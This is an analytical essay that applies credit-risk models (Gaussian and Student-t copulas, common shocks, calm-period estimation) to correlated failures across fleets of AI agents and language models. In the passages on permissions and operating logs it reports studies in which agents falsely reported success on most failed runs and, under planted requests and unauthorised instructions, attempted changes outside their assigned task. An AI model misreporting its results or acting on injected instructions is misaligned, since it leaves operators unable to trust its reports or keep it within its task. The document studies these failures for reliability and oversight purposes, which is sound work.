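*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proposes a bound that does not assume any copula. The bound is the worst case among all joint patterns of success and failure compatible with the measurements. It always held in the simulations, but it can be far below the actual success rate. In one group, all four agents succeeded together on 53 percent of missions, but the bound based on single agents and pairs guaranteed only 25 percent. Adding records of three agents at a time raised the guarantee to 41 percent, but nobody could measure every combination in a fleet of 10,000 agents.

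The choice of data can cause the same problem as the choice of model. An operator who estimates a fleet's correlation from same-task tests is measuring the wrong quantity, and running more tests will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

### What makes copies differ

Copies of one model have identical weights, but four things can still make them behave differently: random sampling, context, tools and permissions.

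Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so copies given the same input can act differently. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that repeated runs mostly chose the same tools in the same order (average consistency score 0.87) but varied more in the details they gave those tools (0.69). The variation in details was not significantly related to success.

Outcomes vary less often than actions. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), repeated runs had mixed results for 22.5 percent of model-task pairs on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, and either all succeeded or all failed for the rest. Partial scores can still differ considerably. On the circuit-reconstruction tasks in *ChiProgramBench* (2026), two runs of GPT-6 Astra differed by an average of 15 percentage points when the agent had no description of the circuit's function.

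Researchers at Anthropic found that errors became less consistent between runs as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Failures on the same task may therefore be less correlated for long assignments than for short questions. However, agents that behave consistently can still be wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents behaved consistently in 61 combinations of model and hard task, and their answers were marked wrong in 52 of them.

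Random sampling can keep copies of a model from all failing together only if each copy has some chance of succeeding. If an update makes failure nearly certain, almost all the copies will fail on the same day, though perhaps in slightly different ways.

Context varies more among deployed instances than in most experiments, because each instance has its own documents and conversation. Operators can also separate contexts deliberately, for example by having one copy write a program and another write its tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that the second copy may adopt the first's misunderstanding if it reads the first's code or reasoning. The paper leaves open whether separate contexts are enough or the tests also need to come from a different model.

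Tools can make similar copies differ or different models fail together. *ProbeAgent* (2026) grouped agents' failures by type and compared pairs of setups. Of the 9 pairs that differed only in model version or in harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, 4 shared a type of failure, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. Nine pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that changing only the harness or the model version leaves many weaknesses in place.

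He and Yu describe how a shared tool can undermine a group of reviewers that run on different AI models. If three of five reviewers must approve a change to a computer system, and three of them rely on the same outdated data feed, that single fault can produce a wrong approval, whichever models they run on. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers without raising the required number of approvals can't increase the number of separate faults needed for a wrong decision. Their evidence is theoretical, supported by simulations, and they assume that someone has identified the shared sources correctly.

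Permissions mainly affect how much harm a failure can do. When Lia and Dipta planted a request to change something in an app outside the assigned task, agents attempted the change in about a quarter of runs, and the simulated apps usually allowed it. An operator could prevent that harm by withholding access to those apps, even if every copy still attempted the change.

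## Correlation estimated from calm periods

An operator whose instances do unrelated work needs to know the same-day correlation. Measuring it takes many days of data, just as measuring default correlation takes many years of data. Before 2008, lenders had records of millions of mortgages, but those records covered only a few years, most of them good. An analyst can use such records to estimate the default rate of a good year very precisely and still know little about how much worse a bad year would be.

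### Ten years of a million loans

In the one-factor model, all loans in the same year share a single value of the common factor M. Observing more loans that year gives a more accurate estimate of p(M), the default rate at that value, but does not add another value of M. A bank that follows a million mortgages for ten years therefore has only ten observations of M.

With p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.15, the default rate of a very large pool varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.26 percentage points. If the years are independent, a ten-year average has a standard error of 1.26/√10, or 0.40 points. For a pool of 100 loans, the standard error of the same average would be 0.51 points. Increasing the pool from 100 loans to a million reduces the error by about a fifth, while extending the data from ten years to forty halves it.

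Ten years of data may provide fewer than ten independent observations, because bad years often follow each other. If the common factor has a correlation of 0.5 between one year and the next, ten years contain about as much information on its long-run average as four independent years.

### From yearly default rates to ρ

An analyst can estimate ρ from how much the default rate of a large pool varies between years. Let x be the default rate in one year. Applying N⁻¹ to the formula for p(M) gives

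N⁻¹(x) = (N⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) / √(1−ρ)

M has a variance of 1, so N⁻¹(x) has a variance of V = ρ/(1−ρ). Solving for ρ gives

ρ = V / (1 + V)

An invented ten-year record has default rates of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 1.8, 2.6, 1.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 percent. After conversion with N⁻¹, they average −2.55 and have a variance of 0.122, so the estimate of ρ is 0.122/1.122, or 0.11. The implied p is 0.8 percent, and the 99.9th-percentile default rate is 7.1 percent.

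Adding an eleventh year with a default rate of 4.6 percent, the once-in-44-years crisis of the earlier mortgage example, raises the estimate of ρ to 0.15. It also raises the 99.9th-percentile default rate by two-thirds, to 11.8 percent.

A benign window is a stretch of data in which the common factor never took a bad value. Such windows are common, since ten independent years have a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no 1-in-20 year. The first ten years of the invented record are an example, because a 1-in-20 year for that pool has a default rate of at least 3.3 percent and none of them reached it. The lender's 1-in-1,000 figure is a default rate of 7.1 percent, but if the true values are p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.15, defaults will exceed it about once in 160 years.

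Short samples also tend to give a low ρ for a statistical reason. The analyst doesn't know the true average of N⁻¹(x) and so measures the spread around the sample average, which always lies closer to the observations. With T years of data, the expected mean squared distance is V(T−1)/T, which is 10 percent below V for ten years and 20 percent below for five. Dividing by T−1 instead of T corrects this on average, but the estimate is still too low in 56 percent of ten-year samples, because a few very high estimates offset many that are slightly low.

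The table shows the uncorrected estimates, which are also the maximum-likelihood ones, for a very large pool with a true ρ of 0.15.

| Independent years | Median estimate of ρ | Range of the middle 90% of estimates | Chance that the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.25 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.23 | 65% |
| 30 | 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 59% |

The width of the range matters more than the bias. With p = 1 percent, the two ends of the ten-year range give 99.9th-percentile default rates of 5 and 17 percent.

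The conversion also fails when a year has no defaults, since N⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. For small pools and rare defaults, analysts have to fit the model to the counts directly. Heitfield (2008), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations*, summarises an earlier study in which he and Gordy compared ways of doing this with short records. They found that an accurate estimate of correlation requires either a long history or strong restrictions imposed in advance. Restrictions make the estimate steadier, but they are extra assumptions that the record may be too short to test.

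### What the uncertainty does to capital and ratings

Vasicek's formula for the 99.9th percentile treats p and ρ as known. A lender that has estimated them from ten years of data faces the risk that the estimates are wrong as well as the risk of a bad year. Simulation studies, including one by Tarashev and Zhu in 2008, have examined how such errors distort estimates of portfolio losses.

In the one-factor model, it is simple to calculate how much the second risk adds. If the lender knows p and ρ, it prepares for a year in which N⁻¹(x) is 3.09 standard deviations above its average. If it has estimated both from T independent years, it replaces 3.09, which comes from the normal distribution, with the matching value of Student's t distribution multiplied by √(1 + 1/T). For ten years this is 4.30 × 1.05, or 4.51.

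A lender that estimates p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.15 from ten years of data should then prepare for a default rate of 26 percent instead of 11 percent. With thirty years of data the figure is 14 percent, and with five years it is 78 percent. The ten-year figure would raise the required capital on the earlier $200,000 mortgage from about $5,000 to about $12,700. These estimates are high because they assume the lender knows nothing beyond its own record. Evidence from older recessions or other countries would reduce them, if the lender could be confident that it applied.

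Tranches are even harder to assess. In his 2009 paper on mortgage securities, Heitfield gave the analyst an unrealistically easy task, with independent years, an unlimited number of loans each year, and a known ρ, so only p was uncertain. The table shows the range of the middle 90 percent of estimates.

| Independent years | Loan in the pool, true default probability 10% | Senior tranche of the pool, true value 0.91% | Single safer loan, true value 0.92% |
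|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% to 16.6% | 0.03% to 3.50% | 0.31% to 1.92% |
| 10 | 6.3% to 14.5% | 0.12% to 2.66% | 0.44% to 1.59% |
| 30 | 7.8% to 12.5% | 0.34% to 1.81% | 0.62% to 1.28% |

Thirty years of data on the tranche's collateral are about as useful as five years of data on the single loan. In 2006 nobody had close to thirty years of data on subprime securities.

Errors in ρ add to this. Heitfield calculated their effect for a CDO of 100 company bonds with a true correlation of 0.20. An analyst who used 0.15 would understate the risk of a senior tranche by more than half, and one who used 0.25 would overstate it by 75 percent. Ten years of default data could easily produce either error.

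For company bonds, share prices provide evidence beyond defaults, because a falling share price shows that a company is in trouble even if it never defaults. In Heitfield's calculations, fairly noisy information of this kind improved the estimate of ρ about as much as having four times as many borrowers. Homeowners have no share price, and according to documents that Heitfield cites, Moody's set correlations for asset-backed securities almost entirely from past changes in their ratings. The downturn of 2000 to 2002 had barely affected mortgage securities, so their ratings had presumably had little reason to fall together.

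Heitfield found that adding bonds can improve estimates more than lengthening the record. He compared 400 bonds over five periods with 100 bonds over twenty, keeping the total amount of data the same. When the analyst saw only defaults and recoveries, the typical error in a senior tranche's estimated chance of default was 67 percent with 400 bonds and 99 percent with 100. With 100 bonds, so few default that the luck of individual companies obscures the common factor. More borrowers help until that luck averages out, and a pool of a million mortgages is far past that point.

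He also found that random errors in the inputs made senior tranches look slightly too risky on average, with the median estimate close to the truth. His simulations assumed an essentially unbiased estimator and did not single out calm periods. Random error alone therefore can't explain why ratings were too optimistic, whereas using data from a calm period lowers the estimates of both p and ρ.

### How rising house prices hid distress

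Mortgage records from the boom had another weakness, because rising house prices allowed borrowers in trouble to avoid default. A borrower who owes $180,000 on a $200,000 house might lose her job. If the house has risen by 10 percent, she can sell it for $220,000, pay 6 percent ($13,200) in selling costs, repay the loan and keep $26,800. She could instead refinance with a larger loan and use the extra cash to keep up her payments. Either way, the old loan enters the record as repaid early. If the house has fallen by 10 percent, selling it at the same 6 percent cost leaves her $10,800 short, and she may well default.

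The effect on an estimate of ρ can be extreme. Suppose that between 4 and 6 percent of borrowers get into trouble each year and that, while house prices rise, four in five of them avoid default by selling or refinancing. Recorded default rates stay between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, which implies a ρ of at most 0.006. In the first year of falling prices, 5 percent of borrowers get into trouble as usual, but none can sell or refinance, so all of them default. A model fitted to the earlier years puts the probability of a default rate that high below 1 in 10¹⁸. House prices are the common factor, and the analyst's data covers only years when they rose.

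In *Contagion in Subprime Mortgage Defaults*, Heinen, Kau and colleagues (2014) followed 31,962 adjustable-rate subprime loans in Los Angeles through both the boom and the fall, from the third quarter of 2000 to the second quarter of 2011. In each quarter a loan could default, be repaid early or continue. They first estimated each loan's chance of default from information such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house price, and recent changes in local prices. Then they took a large random sample of loan pairs and measured how much defaults coincided beyond what those individual chances explained.

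Defaults were more dependent on one another when the loans were close together and when house prices did badly. A fall in prices therefore made each default more likely and also strengthened the link between defaults. An analyst with data only from the boom would have missed both effects, even with a perfect method for estimating ρ.

The study, a preliminary draft, also has too few observations. Its 239,486 loan-quarters come from one metropolitan area over 44 quarters, roughly one boom and one fall in prices. Loans made after early 2005 defaulted far more often than earlier ones, so Heinen and colleagues fitted separate default models to the two groups. Some of that difference may reflect a change in the loans themselves, which a longer record of the older loans would not have revealed.

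### Test runs under one set of conditions

A developer can test an AI model a million times in an afternoon. If all the runs use the same weights, tools and kind of input, the developer learns the failure rate under those conditions precisely, but not how much it would change under others, because it has observed only one set of conditions. Likewise, a developer that has released ten versions has only ten observations for estimating how much failure rates differ between versions, however many times it tested each one.

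A large count of clean instance-days can be badly misleading when instances fail together. The earlier fleet of 10,000 instances that always fail together has no failures in 96 percent of years, and it logs 3.65 million clean instance-days in each of those years. An analyst who treated these as independent would conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that an instance fails on fewer than 1 in 1.2 million days. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, about 120 times higher.

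The correct calculation uses the 365 days. At the same confidence level, a clean year shows only that the fleet fails together on fewer than about 1 in 122 days. To establish a limit of 1 in 10,000 days, the operator would need 82 years of clean operation with no relevant change in the model, its tools or its work.

Operating logs can also hide trouble, much as early repayments did. If the fleet makes 50 mistakes on an ordinary day and human reviewers can correct up to 60 a day before they do any harm, a log that records only harm will be empty. When a shared fault produces 500 mistakes in a day, 440 get past the reviewers, and the operator has had no warning from the log. An operator who counted corrected mistakes would at least see the ordinary 50 and how much that number varied.

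Some failures are never logged because an agent can report success on a task it has failed. A loan default is hard to overlook, since the lender is missing a payment. In the experiment with planted hazards, Lia and Dipta found that agents reported success in 81 percent of failed runs without hazards and 88 percent of failed runs with all of them, averaged over 16 models. An operator who relied on the agents' own reports would therefore undercount failures, and would miss a slightly larger share of them under bad conditions.

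### Testing agents in bad conditions

AI developers have one large advantage over mortgage lenders. They can make an agent's environment worse and run the same task again, whereas nobody could make house prices fall across the United States to see how many borrowers would default.

Lia and Dipta tested models on 618 tasks. Each task had a clean version, a version with all the hazards that suited it, and a separate version for each hazard. On average, the models lost 42 percent of their clean-version successes to an instruction from someone with no authority over the task, 10 percent to a request planted in a record, 19 percent to a request that involved an app outside the task, and 22 percent to an error message that left it unclear whether an action had gone through.

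The models' results without hazards were a poor guide to their results with hazards. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth without hazards and first with all of them, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from a tie for third place to eighth. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 7.5 to 70.5 percent. With 618 tasks and four attempts at each, the sampling error in the 7.5 percent figure is only about two percentage points. More runs without hazards would have made that estimate more precise, but no closer to 70.5 percent.

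Small differences in conditions also affected how often the models failed. Planted requests reduced the models' successes by 3.6 percent when they arrived in an email and by 24.3 percent when they arrived in a text message. Up to 19 percent of the failures that Lia and Dipta recorded with all the hazards present occurred in none of the matching single-hazard runs, so testing hazards one at a time would have missed them.

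The experiment measured failure rates but not correlation between instances, because each run had its own simulated world and no two instances faced the same bad conditions together. It does supply values of p(M) for bad conditions, which are missing from data collected in a calm period. But testers still have to think of the hazards to include, so the tests will miss a shared fault that nobody has imagined.

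### What insurers infer from the record

Insurers already have to judge this risk, because they may cover many companies that depend on the same model. They use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that a single cause will produce claims on many policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments of large general-purpose models.

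In the report, which was led by a company that specialises in AI insurance, an index of public AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80 percent over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. A falling average is also compatible with any correlation between failures, just as low mortgage default rates in 2005 were compatible with any correlation between defaults.

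For companies that build on or use other firms' models, Trout and colleagues think insurers can manage accumulation risk with exclusions and caps on particular kinds of loss. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider, which they consider uninsurable for now. An insurer that does this does not need to estimate ρ for provider failures, but its customers bear the joint loss.

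It also works only if the policies contain such terms. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning policies written for other risks, in which AI is neither priced nor clearly excluded. They say many insurers are adding exclusions. But the trade press article *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI.

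Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely more on technical tests and on models of possible catastrophes, because they don't expect waiting for more claims to solve the problem. They estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months and that data on AI losses become outdated within months. At that rate, an insurer may never collect ten years of comparable data.

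In a report that Cueto describes, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen distinguish concentration, where companies depend on the same provider, from correlation, where apparently separate systems share data, design or decision logic and fail in similar ways. A company can find concentration by listing its suppliers, but a calm record can hide correlation, which may become visible only through a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits at unrelated companies, after losses have begun.

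The warning is expert judgement based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, and includes no estimate of how often such failures will occur. The report's example of a shared dependency is the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million devices in 2024. The update had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that one update can disable machines at thousands of unrelated organisations on the same day.

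A reasonable estimate can be possible even with a thin record. Trout and colleagues give the example of nuclear insurers, who had very little data but by the 1970s put the frequency of serious accidents at about 1 in 400 reactor-years. A government report from the same period estimated 1 in 20,000, and a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging for estimates of how often single reactors have accidents, but it does not test whether anyone can estimate how many will fail together.

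Anyone who uses a clean log or many similar tests to conclude that AI instances fail independently is likely to repeat the pre-2008 error. AI operators have even fewer comparable periods to learn from than mortgage lenders had, and each new version partly resets their record. They can avoid half of the error by testing how a fleet behaves under conditions that have not yet occurred. However, ρ depends just as much on how often those conditions occur, which is harder to find out.

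## Tails that are too thin

An operator who knows ρ exactly still needs a formula to calculate the chance that many members fail together. The one-factor model uses the Gaussian copula, which joins separate failure probabilities through correlated normal variables. Other copulas can give a very different chance for the same p and ρ.

### Tail dependence

Tail dependence is the chance that one variable is extreme given that another is, in the limit of ever more extreme values. For two members of a pool with failure probability p, it is the limit of

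P(both fail) / p

as p falls toward zero. This ratio is the chance that the second member fails given that the first has failed.

In the Gaussian copula the limit is zero whenever ρ is below 1. Suppose the first member's hidden variable sits exactly at its failure threshold x. The second member's variable is then normal with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ², so its chance of lying below x is

N( x·√((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) )

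As failures become rarer, x moves toward minus infinity and this chance goes to zero. With ρ = 0.15 and p = 1 in 10,000, the threshold is −3.72. If the first variable is at −3.72, the second averages only −0.56 and must fall far below that average to fail as well. Tail dependence is twice the limit of this chance, because either member can be the one at the threshold, so it is also zero.

The Student-t copula changes one step. It starts with the same correlated normal variables and divides all of them by a single positive random number, √(ξ/ν), where ξ is the sum of ν squared standard normal variables. The divisor is usually close to 1. When it happens to be small, it enlarges every variable at once, and many members cross their thresholds together. The number ν, called the degrees of freedom, controls how much the divisor varies. A low ν gives fat tails, and a very high ν gives back the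 Gaussian copula. Its tail dependence is

λ = 2·t( −√((ν+1)(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) )

where t is the distribution function of a Student's t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. This is positive even at ρ = 0. Schmidt points out in a primer on copulas that uncorrelated variables are not independent here, because they still share the divisor.

The table shows the chance that a second member fails given that the first has failed, at ρ = 0.15.

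| Failure probability p | Independent | Gaussian copula | Student-t copula, ν = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.45% | 3.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.0% |
| Limit as p goes to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |

At p = 1 percent, the Student-t figure is a little over twice the Gaussian one. At p = 0.01 percent, the failure rate of the instances in the earlier fleet, the Student-t figure is about 25 times the Gaussian one. The choice of copula therefore matters most for rare failures, for which there is the least data.

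### Evidence before the crisis

Researchers had tested the Gaussian assumption on company data before 2007. In *Extreme events and multi-name credit derivatives*, Mashal, Naldi and Zeevi (2003) used daily returns from December 2000 to November 2002 for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. They estimated the degrees of freedom at 12 for the companies' asset values and 13 for their share prices. For both, they rejected any value below 10 or above 16 with 99 percent confidence, and they rejected the Gaussian copula with near certainty. Monthly share returns from 1991 to 2001 gave similar results, so the joint extremes did not disappear over longer intervals.

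They then valued tranches on a $100 million portfolio of 100 companies. Both copulas had the same default probabilities and an asset correlation of 0.20.

| Losses covered, as a share of the portfolio | Expected loss, Gaussian | Expected loss, Student-t (ν = 12) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | $2,256,000 | $2,012,000 | −11% |
| 5% to 10% | $533,000 | $602,000 | +13% |
| 10% to 15% | $146,000 | $221,000 | +51% |
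| 15% to 20% | $42,000 | $90,000 | +117% |
| 20% to 100% | $16,000 | $59,000 | +265% |

The total expected loss is about $3 million in both columns. Like a higher ρ, the Student-t copula shifts losses from the junior investor to the senior one.

This evidence is limited, and none of it concerns mortgages. The asset values came from a model that derives them from share prices, so the similar result for asset values does not independently confirm the result for shares. Mashal and colleagues also had to assume that defaults over five years coincide in the same way as daily or monthly share returns, because there were too few joint defaults to test that assumption.

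### The correlation skew

Traders could see much the same thing in market prices. If the Gaussian copula had been right, a single value of ρ would have reproduced the price of every standardised tranche on the same pool.

Andersen and Sidenius plotted the correlations that prices implied for a North American index of companies in May 2004. They used base correlation, the ρ that matches the price of a tranche covering all losses from zero up to a given level. Base correlation rose steeply with that level, a pattern called the correlation skew.

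Traders dealt with the skew by using a different ρ for each level. To value a tranche covering losses from 3 to 7 percent, a trader valued the tranche from 0 to 7 percent at one correlation, valued the tranche from 0 to 3 percent at another, and subtracted. The two calculations concerned the same companies over the same five years, so at most one of the correlations could be right.

The method worked tolerably well for contracts similar to those that already had a market price. Andersen and Sidenius warned that it gave no systematic way to value a pool with different members, or a CDO made of other CDOs, because no one could say which ρ to carry over. Drawing a line between the quoted points could also produce prices that allowed a riskless profit.

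The prices implied a loss distribution with a fat upper tail and a low probability of very small losses. It is hard to get both from a Gaussian copula with a higher ρ or from a Student-t copula, because each also raises the probability that nothing defaults. Andersen and Sidenius got closer by letting each company's dependence on the common factor vary with the factor itself. In one of their six test settings, the weight on the common factor was 0.27 in ordinary conditions and 0.90 when the factor fell below −2, which happens 2.3 percent of the time. This setting produced the steepest skew of the six.

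The market may have been pricing a "disaster state", in which defaults become both more likely and more correlated. Prices can't prove this, because investors in senior tranches may also have wanted extra payment for the risk of losses in a crisis. But the correlation skew showed, three years before the crisis, that the standard model needed a different input for each part of the loss distribution.

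### Common shocks

The failure of a whole fleet remains unlikely in models with fatter tails. Under the Gaussian copula, the chance that half of the fleet of 10,000 instances with ρ = 0.15 fail on the same day is below 1 in 10²¹. Under the Student-t copula, this happens about once in 460,000 years for ν = 12 and once in 1,200 years for ν = 4. Even once in 1,200 years is probably too optimistic for a fleet that one faulty update can disable.

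Credit modellers use the Marshall-Olkin copula to represent common shocks, which make all or most members fail at once. In Schmidt's two-component explanation, each component has its own random clock and the two share a third. A component fails as soon as its own clock or the shared one rings. If each instance's own clock rings once in 1,000 days on average and the shared clock once in 10,000, the chance that the second instance fails in a short period, given that the first does, is about 1 in 11. This chance stays about the same however short the period, whereas in the Gaussian copula it shrinks toward zero.

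For two members, then, a common shock looks like strong tail dependence. The difference appears in larger groups. Chen uses a simple mixture to show it. With probability π a shock makes every member fail, and otherwise each member fails independently with probability a. The chance that all m members fail is

β(m) = π + (1−π)·aᵐ

Let π be 1 percent and a be 5 percent. Each member fails 5.95 percent of the time, and two given members both fail 1.25 percent of the time. Fitting the one-factor Gaussian model to these two figures gives an asset correlation of 0.41. The table compares the fitted model with the truth.

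| Members in the group | True chance that all fail | Fitted Gaussian model | ρ needed to match the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25% | 1.25% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.014% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00% | about 1 in 4 million | 0.92 |

The true chance levels off at 1 percent because the shock makes every member fail. In the Gaussian model, the chance keeps falling toward zero because each member has some chance of surviving however bad the common factor is, and in a large enough group at least one almost certainly does. The last column shows that each group size requires its own ρ, which is the same problem the traders had.

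The Student-t copula has the same flaw in large groups, because every member still has some chance of surviving once the common factor and the divisor are known. In simulations of 53 members, Chen compared a common shock with the Clayton copula, another formula with tail dependence. The fitted Gaussian model underestimated the probability of joint failure by a factor of 4 under the Clayton copula and by more than 10 million under the shock. A crude measure of correlation exaggerates both ratios, but the difference between them is real. Strengthening the Clayton copula's tail dependence reduced the error to a factor of 2.6, because it also raised the correlation between pairs, which the Gaussian model takes into account.

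### Why pairs are not enough

Measuring correlations between pairs, however carefully, cannot detect a common shock. Chen shows this with an example of three models that are each wrong half the time. In the first case, none of them is wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest. In the second, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on the rest. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both cases, but all three models fail together only in the second.

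In both cases, any two models are wrong together on 25 percent of the questions, as independent models would be, so the correlation between every pair is zero. Yet all three models are wrong together on none of the questions in the first case and on 25 percent in the second. Three fully independent models would be wrong together on 12.5 percent.

The failure rates of single models and pairs are not enough to determine the joint distribution. Three models have eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so seven of them are free, but the single and pair failure rates supply only six numbers. With ten models there are 1,023 free probabilities and only 55 numbers, and the gap grows quickly as more models are added.

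In the mixture above, the figures for single members and pairs allow any chance from 0 to 1.25 percent that a group of ten fails together. Choosing a copula fixes one value in this range by assumption. The mathematics is old, as Chen acknowledges, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses the same fact in its example of three agents with two possible failure patterns.

### The Gaussian copula for language models

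*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) nevertheless uses the Gaussian copula to model AI errors. The paper studies how to choose which language models to combine when a user can query only a few. When all pairs of models are equally correlated, its equation for joint errors is Vasicek's, with the difficulty of the question in place of the state of the economy.

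They use it to prove that combining more models stops helping at some point. If each model has an error rate e, the error of the best possible combination cannot fall below

N( N⁻¹(e) / √ρ )

For models that are right 80 percent of the time with ρ = 0.5, this limit is about 12 percent, however many models vote. Turkmen and colleagues report that a simulated Gaussian copula captures the errors of real models well.

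Chen reaches the opposite conclusion, but about a different part of the distribution. Chen looks at how often all the models are wrong together, while a vote fails when about half of them are wrong. A correlation model can fit the middle of a distribution and miss its end, as was clear from the base correlations for CDOs. Turkmen and colleagues also use a different kind of test, with true-or-false and positive-or-negative answers.

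The mathematics problems in Chen's main test come from MATH-500, a set that requires written answers. Chen compared the 5.2 percent of problems on which all 67 models failed with three predictions:

- The one-factor Gaussian copula, with a single average correlation of 0.78, predicts 2.1 percent.
- The full Gaussian copula, with a separate correlation for each of the 2,211 pairs, predicts 2.3 percent.
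- A Clayton copula fitted to the average rate at which two models fail together predicts 2.6 percent.

The full copula gives every pair of models its own correlation, which hardly changed the prediction. This answers the objection that a single average correlation is too crude for 67 very different models. Chen had to adjust the measured correlations because no set of normal variables could have all of them at once. The adjustment lowered their average to 0.74, which makes the remaining gap look slightly larger than it should.

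The gap also grows with the number of models, as it does in the mixture. When Chen drew random subsets, the one-factor model's estimate was exact for pairs, by construction, but too low by a factor of 2.5 for the whole group.

| Test | Models | Problems on which all failed | Observed rate divided by one-factor prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 2.5 |
| Hardest level of the same kind of problem | 67 | 13 of 298 (4.4%) | 8.3 |
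| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 3.1 |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | none to measure |
| Graduate science, written answers | 18 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | not reported |

These counts are small. For MATH-500, the 95 percent confidence interval for the joint failure rate is 3.0 to 8.1 percent, and the 90 percent interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.4. The ratio of 8.3 in the second row is high partly because the models' errors were less correlated on that test, which lowered the prediction. At the correlation measured on MATH-500, the ratio would be 3.3.

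An earlier version of Chen's analysis put the MATH-500 ratio at 32. It used the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong scores, 0.53, in place of the correlation between their hidden variables, 0.78. This error accounted for most of the apparent gap. A credit analyst makes the same mistake by entering a default correlation as ρ. Anyone who reads that a Gaussian model underestimates joint AI failures by a factor of ten or more should therefore first check which correlation the model used.

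Guessing explains the multiple-choice result. If 52 models each guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong on about 3 questions in 10 million. Real models don't guess independently, but a few lucky guesses are enough to hide a question that none of them can answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers to the same science questions, joint failures appeared. Part of that change may come from using 18 models instead of 52, since a smaller group is more likely to fail together. Most work that companies give to AI agents has no list of options to guess from, so the written format is more relevant.

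### Impossible or mislabelled questions

A question with a wrong answer key looks the same as a common shock, because the grader marks every model wrong whatever it writes. A question also looks this way if it is missing an assumption or if the grader rejects the form of a correct answer.

Even a few such questions would matter. The full copula predicts that all the models fail on about 8 of the 330 MATH-500 problems, but they all failed on 17. Nine bad problems, under 3 percent of the test, would account for the gap. Slightly more might be needed, because removing bad problems would also lower the measured correlations and therefore the prediction. Chen does not report checking the answer keys for these 17 problems. An automatic grader had earlier misread long answers, which shifted the models' scores by 5 percentage points on average, and Chen then regraded everything.

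In the programming test, by contrast, a wrong answer key can't explain why all 18 models failed on five of the problems, because Chen kept only problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader. The gap there is also statistically clear, though with only five such failures the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.2.

On the science questions, the measured frequency of joint failures varied sixfold depending on the grading rule. Five AI judges assessed each written answer. All the models failed on 10 of 79 questions under majority vote, on 3 if one favourable judge was enough to pass an answer, and on 19 if the judges had to be unanimous.

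Failures on questions that are merely very hard are real failures, but they need not involve a shock that makes failure certain. If each of 67 models independently had a 99 percent chance of failing a certain kind of problem, all of them would fail on about half of such problems. Chen interprets the results as evidence of a shock that no pairwise measure can represent. The data support the weaker claim that joint failures are more common than the fitted copulas predict. Seventeen events are too few to distinguish certain failure from nearly certain failure. Better models may also solve those problems next year, which would remove this particular shared weakness.

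### Whether the error would recur

Chen's result concerns same-task failures, so it is more relevant to backups and voting than to a fleet whose instances do unrelated work. In the mission experiment, copies of one model failed together on the same task so often that an operator is unlikely to mistake them for nearly independent. That mistake is a greater danger with same-day failures, because correlations between pairs will look tiny and no one has yet measured the tail.

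The same error seems likely to recur with AI instances, in a worse form. No single event makes every borrower in a country default on the same day, so a smooth common factor is a reasonable first description of individual loans. A faulty update that reaches every copy of an AI model is much more like the common shock in a Marshall-Olkin copula, which makes many components fail at once, than like a slow change in the economy. An analyst who fits a Gaussian copula to ordinary failures would assign almost no probability to such an event.

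The remedy is easier for AI than it was for credit. Andersen and Sidenius found that a Marshall-Olkin model could produce the skew, but they considered it impractical because someone had to decide which abstract shocks would hit which of hundreds of companies. An AI operator can look up much of this in its own records, which should show which instances share a model version, tool or data feed. It can then list the shocks by name and add each to its risk estimate separately. The records won't show how likely each shock is. In a large fleet, β(m) levels off at that probability, so the estimate of total failure can be no better than a guess about how often a bad update gets through.

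## Regime shifts and feedback

A list of possible shocks describes a fleet as it was when the operator wrote the list. Later, the process that produces failures may change, or one failure may begin to cause others. Both problems occurred in credit markets, and choosing a better value of ρ or a copula with a fatter tail does not solve either one.

### Three explanations for a bad year

Suppose 4.6 percent of the loans in a large pool default in one year. Under the lender's model, with p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.15, a year that bad occurs about once in 44 years. This may have happened by chance, in which case the model is still right and the default rate in a typical coming year is 0.58 percent.

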